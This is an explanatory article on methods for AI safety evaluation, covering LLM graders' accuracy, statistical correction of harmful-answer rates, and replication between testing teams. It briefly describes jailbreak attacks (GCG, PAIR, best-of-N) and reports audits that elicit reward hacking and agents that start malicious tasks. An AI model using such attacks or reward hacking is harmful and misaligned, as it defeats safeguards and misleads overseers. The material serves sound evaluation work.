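Researchers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a grader from another company and trust the result if the two graders agree. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this practice in a preregistered study of 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Five graders from three companies judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. If a grader's verdict changed with the order, the result counted as a tie.

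The graders agreed poorly with individual votes, with a median kappa of 0.22. Han and Kim had predicted that the graders' overall rankings would still be close to the human one. They required a median above 0.8 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, but the median was 0.67. The nine tested systems form 36 pairs. The two best graders each ordered 2 of those pairs differently from the voters, two others 6 each, and the worst 15.

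A grader's consistency did not predict its agreement with people. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result every time it repeated a set of comparisons, but its kappa with the voters was only 0.30.

The study then checked how often the graders agreed with the human votes on 23 pairs of systems for which those votes gave a clear winner.

| Source of the conclusion | Clear conclusions | Same as the voters |
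|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Luna and either of the others agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring two graders to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, as Han and Kim had predicted. But the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes, and the requirement left only 8 of the 23 pairs with any conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree didn't improve accuracy, because both were wrong about the same pair. Without the human votes, a researcher could not have told whether two graders agreed because they were right or because they had made the same mistake. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor results may be due to that setting rather than the model.

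The human votes have limits too. When Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. The graders may share a bias, or the voter may have made an odd choice that any careful reader would reject. Han and Kim point out that a single vote isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, which is a good reason for a safety team to have at least two people label each answer.

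Han and Kim had registered six graders but dropped the sixth, an open model from a fourth organisation, because they did not open another hosting account. They made that decision after seeing the results of the three graders from Anthropic. They disclose this, but the missing grader might have changed the findings.

The prediction about rankings would have failed even with a result from the sixth grader. The other five graders' tau values were 0.17, 0.67, 0.67, 0.89 and 0.89, so if the sixth had matched the human ranking perfectly, the median would have been 0.78, below the required 0.8. The finding about two graders agreeing is less secure because it depends on one poor grader out of three, and a fourth could have made the gain larger or smaller.

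These studies suggest comparing the size of an effect with how much it moves when the grader changes. The choice of grader matters little for a 15-point effect that moves by 0.2 points, but it changes the conclusion when a 7-point lead becomes a deficit. If the imaginary team measures a rise of 4.5 points with its first grader and 0.5 with its second, it should report both figures and turn to human labels, since it has no other basis for preferring one.

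### Human labels on jailbreak answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows how badly graders can do on the answers that matter most in a safety test. The researchers took 100 of HarmBench's harmful requests and sent them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sent the requests directly and through four attacks:

- GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt, chosen to make the model start its answer by agreeing.
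- A variant of GCG also uses a grader's scores to improve the string.
- PAIR has another language model keep rewriting the prompt.
- Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies, up to 10,000 for each request.

People rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

The paper's abstract gives 6,642 labelled answers, but a later passage gives 6,442. The larger figure is almost certainly right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside labellers for another 4,272, which adds up to 6,642.

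A second inconsistency affects how to read the results. The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 answers. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5. If so, the two harmless ratings must cover at least two-fifths of the answers, well above 22%.

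People labelled only answers that another grader, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. If the counts are right, they agreed that only about one in five of those answers was harmful.

The researchers then tested four other graders on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was often close to that, and it shifted in three ways:

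- *By attack.* JailJudge, one of the graders, gives a score for each answer. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48% for the variant of GCG to 64% for ordinary GCG. A different cut-off would not help much, since the scores themselves barely separate the two groups.
- *By model.* On direct requests, HarmBench's own classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.
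- *By topic.* Accuracy also differed between categories of harm, and between individual requests within them.

These shifts can directly distort comparisons between arms. If a grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer, two models with the same true rate of harmful answers can easily get different scores.

The title overstates the finding, though. The study shows only that graders are poor at deciding which suspicious-looking answers are really harmful. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which are the easiest answers to grade. Suppose a grader is right about all of 800 plain refusals and 55% of 200 difficult answers. Its accuracy is 91% overall but close to a coin flip on the difficult ones. Including more plain refusals may partly explain why earlier studies found much higher agreement between graders and people.

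The labels also can't show how much harm the graders missed, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT passed. If it mistook a harmful answer for a refusal, no human labeller saw that answer. The researchers explain that most of the passed answers would have been plain refusals and that labelling them would have used up the budget.

False alarms still inflated attack success rates, especially for best-of-N, which makes thousands of attempts. To correct this, the researchers multiplied each success rate by the grader's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful. In the comparison they highlight, the correction moved best-of-N from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest.

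The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request. At 22% precision, one flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful. If errors are independent, ten flagged answers have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful answer. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a grader that wrongly flags one answer to a request will probably wrongly flag similar answers too.

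Their other remedy is ReliableBench, a subset of 41 requests on which the graders did best. Average accuracy on it is 70%, compared with 57% on the full set according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. The subset would make comparisons more dependable, but it leaves out the requests that graders handle worst, which an attacker has no reason to avoid.

### Labelling a sample from each arm

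The imaginary team needs labels that show the grader's false alarms and missed harm for each model separately. It can randomly sample answers from the original model and from the fine-tuned model, mix them together, and give them to people who can't see which model wrote an answer or what the grader decided. As with the sentinel set, two people should label each answer and a third should settle disagreements.

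Random sampling is important because the grader's verdict must not determine which answers people read. A team may label a larger share of the flagged answers, since they contain more of the harm, but it then has to weight the results to correct for the imbalance.

Harfi and colleagues had raters label 60 answers from five models, chosen to be split almost evenly between those the grader had passed, failed or given partial credit. The raters could not see the model or the verdict. On the 45 answers that got at least three ratings, the majority matched the grader 29 times, or 64%. Sampling all three verdicts is better than labelling only the passes, because it can reveal errors in both directions. But because the sample was artificially balanced, agreement on ordinary answers could be higher or lower than 64%. Each model also had only 7 to 11 of the 45 answers, far too few to show whether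 the grader was more accurate on one model than another.

In that study, the researchers excluded a rater whose agreement with the grader was too low. They had set this rule in advance, and it changed little, raising kappa from 0.48 to 0.50 on a version of the measure that gives credit for near misses. But tests of a grader should avoid this rule, because removing people who disagree with the grader makes it look better. It is safer to check raters against example answers with agreed labels, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did with a ten-question quiz.

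### Correcting the rates

Human labels allow the team to work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. With q for the measured rate, the error formula from the running example is:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp). Subtracting (1 − Sp) from both sides and dividing by (Se + Sp − 1) gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

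The grader's sensitivity was 75% in both arms, and its specificity was 95% for the original model and 90% for the fine-tuned one. Using each arm's own figures:

- Original model: (0.120 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.070 / 0.70 = 10%
- Fine-tuned model: (0.165 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.065 / 0.65 = 10%

The false rise disappears. But suppose the team had combined the labels from both arms and used the average specificity of 92.5% for each:

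- Original model: (0.120 + 0.925 − 1) / 0.675 = 6.7%
- Fine-tuned model: (0.165 + 0.925 − 1) / 0.675 = 13.3%

The false rise has grown from 4.5 points to 6.7. This always happens when a team uses the same error rates for both arms, such as rates taken from a grader's published test results. The correction then divides the measured difference by (Se + Sp − 1), which is less than 1 for any imperfect grader. Readers of a study that "corrected for grader error" should check whether it estimated the errors separately for each arm.

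The formula also gives unreliable estimates when a grader is close to guessing. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so for a grader with 54% accuracy, Se + Sp − 1 is only 0.08. The formula divides by this number, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by 12.5.

### What the correction costs

Before it can correct anything, the team has to establish that the two specificities really differ, and this takes a lot of labels. With 200 harmless labelled answers in each arm, the standard error of the difference is:

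√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 2.6 points

The 5-point difference is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. With 400 harmless answers per arm, it is 2.7 standard errors.

People can't know which answers are harmless until they have read them. If the true harmful rate is 10%, the team has to label about 444 random answers per arm to find 400 harmless ones. That is 888 answers across both arms, or 1,776 readings if two people label each answer. Raters in the *ProactBench* study typically took about four minutes per rating. At that pace, 1,776 readings would take nearly 120 hours, though phishing emails should be quicker to judge than long dialogues.

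With so many labels, the team can estimate the true rates in other ways, some more precise than the formula. The simplest is to use the human labels alone.

Another is to weight the labels by verdict. The team finds the share of truly harmful answers among those the grader flagged and among those it passed, and combines the two in proportion:

p = q × (harmful share of flagged answers) + (1 − q) × (harmful share of passed answers)

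For the original model, 75 of the 120 flagged answers and 25 of the 880 passed answers are harmful. This gives p = 0.120 × 0.625 + 0.880 × 0.028 = 7.5% + 2.5% = 10%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses only the first term in its precision correction, because the passed answers were not labelled. Applying that correction to each arm of the running example would remove the false rise but put both models at 7.5%.

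*Prediction-powered inference*, a newer method, starts with the grader's rate and adds the average difference between the human label and the grader's verdict on the labelled answers. For the fine-tuned model, the estimate is 16.5% − 6.5% = 10%. Han and Kim planned to include this method in their study but did not.

The table compares these methods for the running example, with 444 random labels per arm and treating the arms as independent.

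| Method | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 12.0% | 16.5% | 1.6 points |
| Grader × precision, by arm | 7.5% | 7.5% | 1.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula, by arm | 10% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 10% | 10% | 2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | 10% | 2.0 points |
| Labels weighted by verdict | 10% | 10% | 1.8 points |

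The formula gives a less accurate estimate than the human labels it relies on, because dividing by (Se + Sp − 1) also magnifies random error. It is more useful when the labels are not a random sample of the arm's answers, for example if the team labelled extra harmful answers to measure sensitivity. Basic prediction-powered inference gains nothing here because this grader makes too many mistakes. Newer versions adjust the weight given to the grader, and for yes-or-no verdicts they match the 1.8 points in the last row.

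None of these methods saves many labels. Even if the grader scored an unlimited number of further answers, the team would need only 42% fewer labels for the original model and 28% fewer for the fine-tuned one. Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, corrections of this kind can't save more than half of the labels.

If the estimated difference were zero, a standard error of 1.8 points would give a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way, which is narrow enough to reject the 4.5-point rise. To claim equivalence, the team needs the 90% interval to fall within the 3-point margin. That interval would extend almost exactly 3 points either way, so even a small estimated difference would make the claim fail.

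All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 of the outside labellers' judgements of whether an answer was harmful and agreed with 95% of them. A 5% error rate among labellers is as large as the gap in specificity that the imaginary team is trying to detect. Errors that are equally common in both arms would mostly make a difference harder to see. But if the labellers also mistake an explanation of phishing for help with it, their labels will appear to confirm the false rise. Hiding the model's name will not prevent this, because the style is visible in the answer. The team therefore has to add a clear rule to the labelling instructions, with worked examples, for refusals that explain the danger, and do so before anyone starts labelling.

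## Having a second team repeat the evaluation

The imaginary team wrote the requests, the grader's instructions and the rules for the human labellers, so one mistake about what counts as help with phishing could affect all three. A second team can do a *rerun*, following the first team's manifest exactly, or a *fresh evaluation*, testing the same claim with its own items, code and graders.

Rerunning the evaluation with the first team's materials tests whether their record is complete, but if the grader misreads the fine-tuned model's refusals, the rerun will find the same false 4.5-point rise. A second team can check whether the finding holds without those materials by running a fresh evaluation. Gringras asked for this kind of repeat because one of the tested models had built most of the pipeline.

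| | Rerun | Fresh evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the teams share | The whole manifest, including items, code and grader | The claim, the definition of harm, the exact models and the primary outcome |
| What the second team does independently | Runs everything on its own machines and accounts | Writes its own items, prompts, parser and grader instructions, and finds its own labellers |
| What a match suggests | The manifest is complete enough to follow | The finding does not depend on the first team's materials |
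| What a mismatch suggests | The manifest omits something, or an endpoint has changed | One team made an error, or the effect varies between sets of items |

The second team shouldn't see the first team's results until it has finished. During a rerun, it should log every question it has to ask, since each one marks a gap in the manifest. If the teams share a definition of harm, both inherit any flaw in it, but without a common definition they may be measuring different things.

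Fresh evaluations and reruns also need different standards for what counts as a mismatch. Suppose the first team measures a rise of 4.5 points and the second measures 1.5. In a fresh evaluation with 1,000 new requests per arm, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points and the difference between them has one of about 2.2, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. In a rerun, both teams use the same requests, so their results should differ only by rerun noise. In the pilot, that noise was about 0.8 points per arm, or 1.1 for the rise. A 3-point difference would be 2.7 times the typical size, and the teams should look for a cause.

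### Swapping one component at a time

Saved answers are the cheapest place to start, because the teams can exchange them and regrade them without calling the tested models again. Suppose a fresh evaluation finds a rise of only 0.5 points, and each team's grader then scores both sets of answers:

| Rise in harmful answers | First team's grader | Second team's grader |
|---|---|---|
| First team's answers | +4.5 | +0.3 |
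| Second team's answers | +4.2 | +0.5 |

The rise depends on the grader and hardly at all on the answers, so the teams can stop checking prompts and endpoints and use human labels to find out which grader is right. If the rise had appeared only in the first team's answers, whichever grader scored them, the cause would be in how the answers were generated. The second team would then send the first team's requests through its own setup and change the template, length limit and endpoint one at a time.

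Making each swap in both directions helps because two faults can combine. For example, a short length limit may do no damage unless the parser reads the verdict from the last line.

### The first joint test by government institutes

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same open model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on the same benchmarks in October and November 2024. The network, made up of government bodies, wanted to learn how to test models together, so the scores mattered little.

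On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but their scores still differed by more than 5 points. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to answer parsing and token limits. Once these problems were fixed, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4%.

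The UK's 94.8% was still 1.6 points below the US score. If the published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 are standard errors, that gap is about two standard errors, so it may not be due to chance. The US and Singapore had used the same worked examples and the UK apparently had not, which could explain the difference.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately chose different prompts. The model scored 82.7 with the US team's prompt, which asked for reasoning and gave detailed instructions that the team had spent time refining. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and 73.3 with the UK's. The teams had given the model different amounts of help, so the gap didn't need debugging. The institutes discussed registering experiments in advance so that teams could settle such choices before testing.

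*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* compares the GSM8K result to three laboratories getting different readings from one blood sample. The post argues that such a discrepancy would prompt an investigation in medicine, whereas the wider field barely reacted to this one. That criticism of the field may be fair, but the institutes did change how they worked.

### What the later exercises changed

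Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes it as a study of whether results change with the language of the test. The third exercise covered agents and had two parts.

In the cybersecurity part of *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two open models with identical settings: ten attempts per task and the same temperature, token limit and tools. Each institute then changed one setting while holding the others constant, except that the tests of different prompts also used a higher temperature. The researchers compared those tests with a separate baseline at that temperature, so the comparison still isolated the effect of the prompt.

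Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success, and raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely increased it. The confidence intervals were wide, so moderate effects remain possible. One of the benchmarks was also very hard for the two models, and a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens.

Transcripts revealed a fault that no rerun could have exposed, because three institutes that run the same broken task will get the same wrong score. The task told the agent to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar trouble, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though some of those attempts might have failed anyway.

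The other part tested how agents handled fraud and sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, while the other institutes translated tasks and labelled the results. This removed differences in setup, but the main results therefore could not show whether institutes working separately would agree.

The institutes used two language-model graders instead of the one in the previous exercise. After feedback from that exercise, they also put the graders' verdicts on a separate sheet so that the verdicts would not influence the human labellers. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one grader disagreed with people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%.

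In most languages the graders were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both graders were stricter. Some disagreements arose because people and graders defined failure differently. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked a failure because it had partly complied, while some graders passed it because it had not finished. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on how to score such cases before testing.

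### When companies tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to a fresh evaluation in 2025. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August.

However, the companies used different tests instead of repeating the same ones, so differences between their reports could come from the prompts or graders as well as from the models. Each company also knows its own models better and may have tuned its prompts and tools to suit them. Because the companies had relaxed some safeguards, a low score did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users would encounter.

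### A shared setup or the strongest one?

Whether two teams should use identical settings depends on the claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mainly concerned with the *harness*, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and memory, which Gringras calls a scaffold. It distinguishes three claims:

- *One system outperforms another.* Evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use one harness or a fixed set chosen in advance.
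- *A system can do a certain task.* Evaluators should use the strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have.
- *A system's safeguards withstand attack.* Evaluators should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question, within a stated budget.

In UK AISI tests that OpenAI cites, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the largest budget. Two teams testing the same model with different budgets could therefore report very different abilities, even if neither made a mistake.

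The choice of harness can matter in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved important context as a run grew longer. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness and 90% with one its developer designed to manage its context. Comparing the 90% with a rival's score on the standard harness would credit the model for gains that came from the harness. But if the test measured a dangerous ability, reporting only the 60% would understate the risk.

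The government network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), makes a similar distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators always to use the same criteria and graders for the outputs they compare, but to let their goal determine how far they standardise prompts and settings. A fresh evaluation can still use a different grader, because each team can apply one grader to both of its arms. The teams can then exchange answers.

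Neither guide fully covers the imaginary team's experiment. The NAAIMES guide leaves out tests of refusals and behavioural tendencies, and OpenAI's doesn't settle how to evaluate claims about misalignment or behavioural tendencies. A controlled comparison is the closest fit because the team wants to know whether fine-tuning changed the model, not how much harm a determined attacker could cause with it.

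OpenAI also has an interest in the rules, since outside evaluators test its models. It asks evaluators who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. That is reasonable for estimating what its customers can do, but Codex could favour OpenAI's models in a comparison with a competitor's models.

### Auditors that write their own tests

Some evaluations have no fixed items to share. In Petri, an automated testing tool, one model, the *auditor*, invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools. A target model responds, and other models grade the conversation. Two teams can use the same tool and the same description of the behaviour to look for and still give the target quite different tests.

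Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, changed what the auditor received before it began. Some auditors got a real codebase for inspiration, and others got transcripts of the target on a related benchmark. Three models graded the conversations from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for *reward hacking*, which here means using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task, with about 20 audits behind each figure:

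| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol tests DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol tests Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 tests DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 tests Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5's score as a target ranged from 1.3 to 9.1, depending on the auditor and the material it was given. The transcripts seem to have helped mainly because they came with the benchmark's abstract. Supplying the abstract alone raised scores by most of the same amount, perhaps because the auditor could learn from it what kind of situation produces the behaviour.

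The researchers then used another team's description of reward hacking and library of codebases. The codebases still lowered scores for three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised them. When they regraded the same audits with the other team's grader, neither effect was statistically significant. They suspect that grader's yes-or-no scale is less sensitive than their ten-point one.

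The extra material had no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions, but this is weak evidence of no effect because the samples were small and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to act as auditor in two of the three harmful-compliance conditions. The study also had no human labels. Still, it is a good reason for a second team to try several auditors, and for the first team to list in its manifest everything the auditor received.

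### Access, secrecy, cost and independence

A second team needs access to the same system, and the company under test often controls that access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face a lopsided power dynamic and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. If a company relaxes its safeguards for one team, another team with an ordinary account will be testing a different system, even if the model's name is the same, and this can affect the results.

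Dangerous test items are hard to share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute advises publishing an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive datasets and jailbreak details. A rerun then needs either a trusted second team or a third party that runs the tests without releasing the items. The US standards agency NIST has begun to offer something like the second option. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, it tests models on datasets that it keeps out of their training. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet solve the problem for jailbreak tests. A fresh evaluation avoids the problem because the second team writes its own requests.

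A fresh evaluation can cost as much as the original, including the human labels. France's institute, in advice that UK AISI also summarises, suggests first working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests. The imaginary team could begin by giving its 2,000 saved answers to the second team's grader to score. Next, the second team could rerun 200 of the requests on both models. That is too few to re-estimate the rise, since the standard error would be about 3.5 points, but comparing the answers and verdicts item by item could expose a missing template or a wrong length limit. The teams would pay for a fresh evaluation only if the rise remained after both checks and somebody planned to act on it.

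The second team's independence depends partly on money. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It asks that companies not own or govern the evaluators, not have other significant business with them, and not pay them based on their findings. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ.

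Two teams that meet those financial conditions may still use the same evaluation package, grader and auditor, and so make the same errors. The institutes reduced this risk in 2024 by using two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. Teams that can't avoid sharing components should list them all, because a fault in any one could produce the same wrong result twice.
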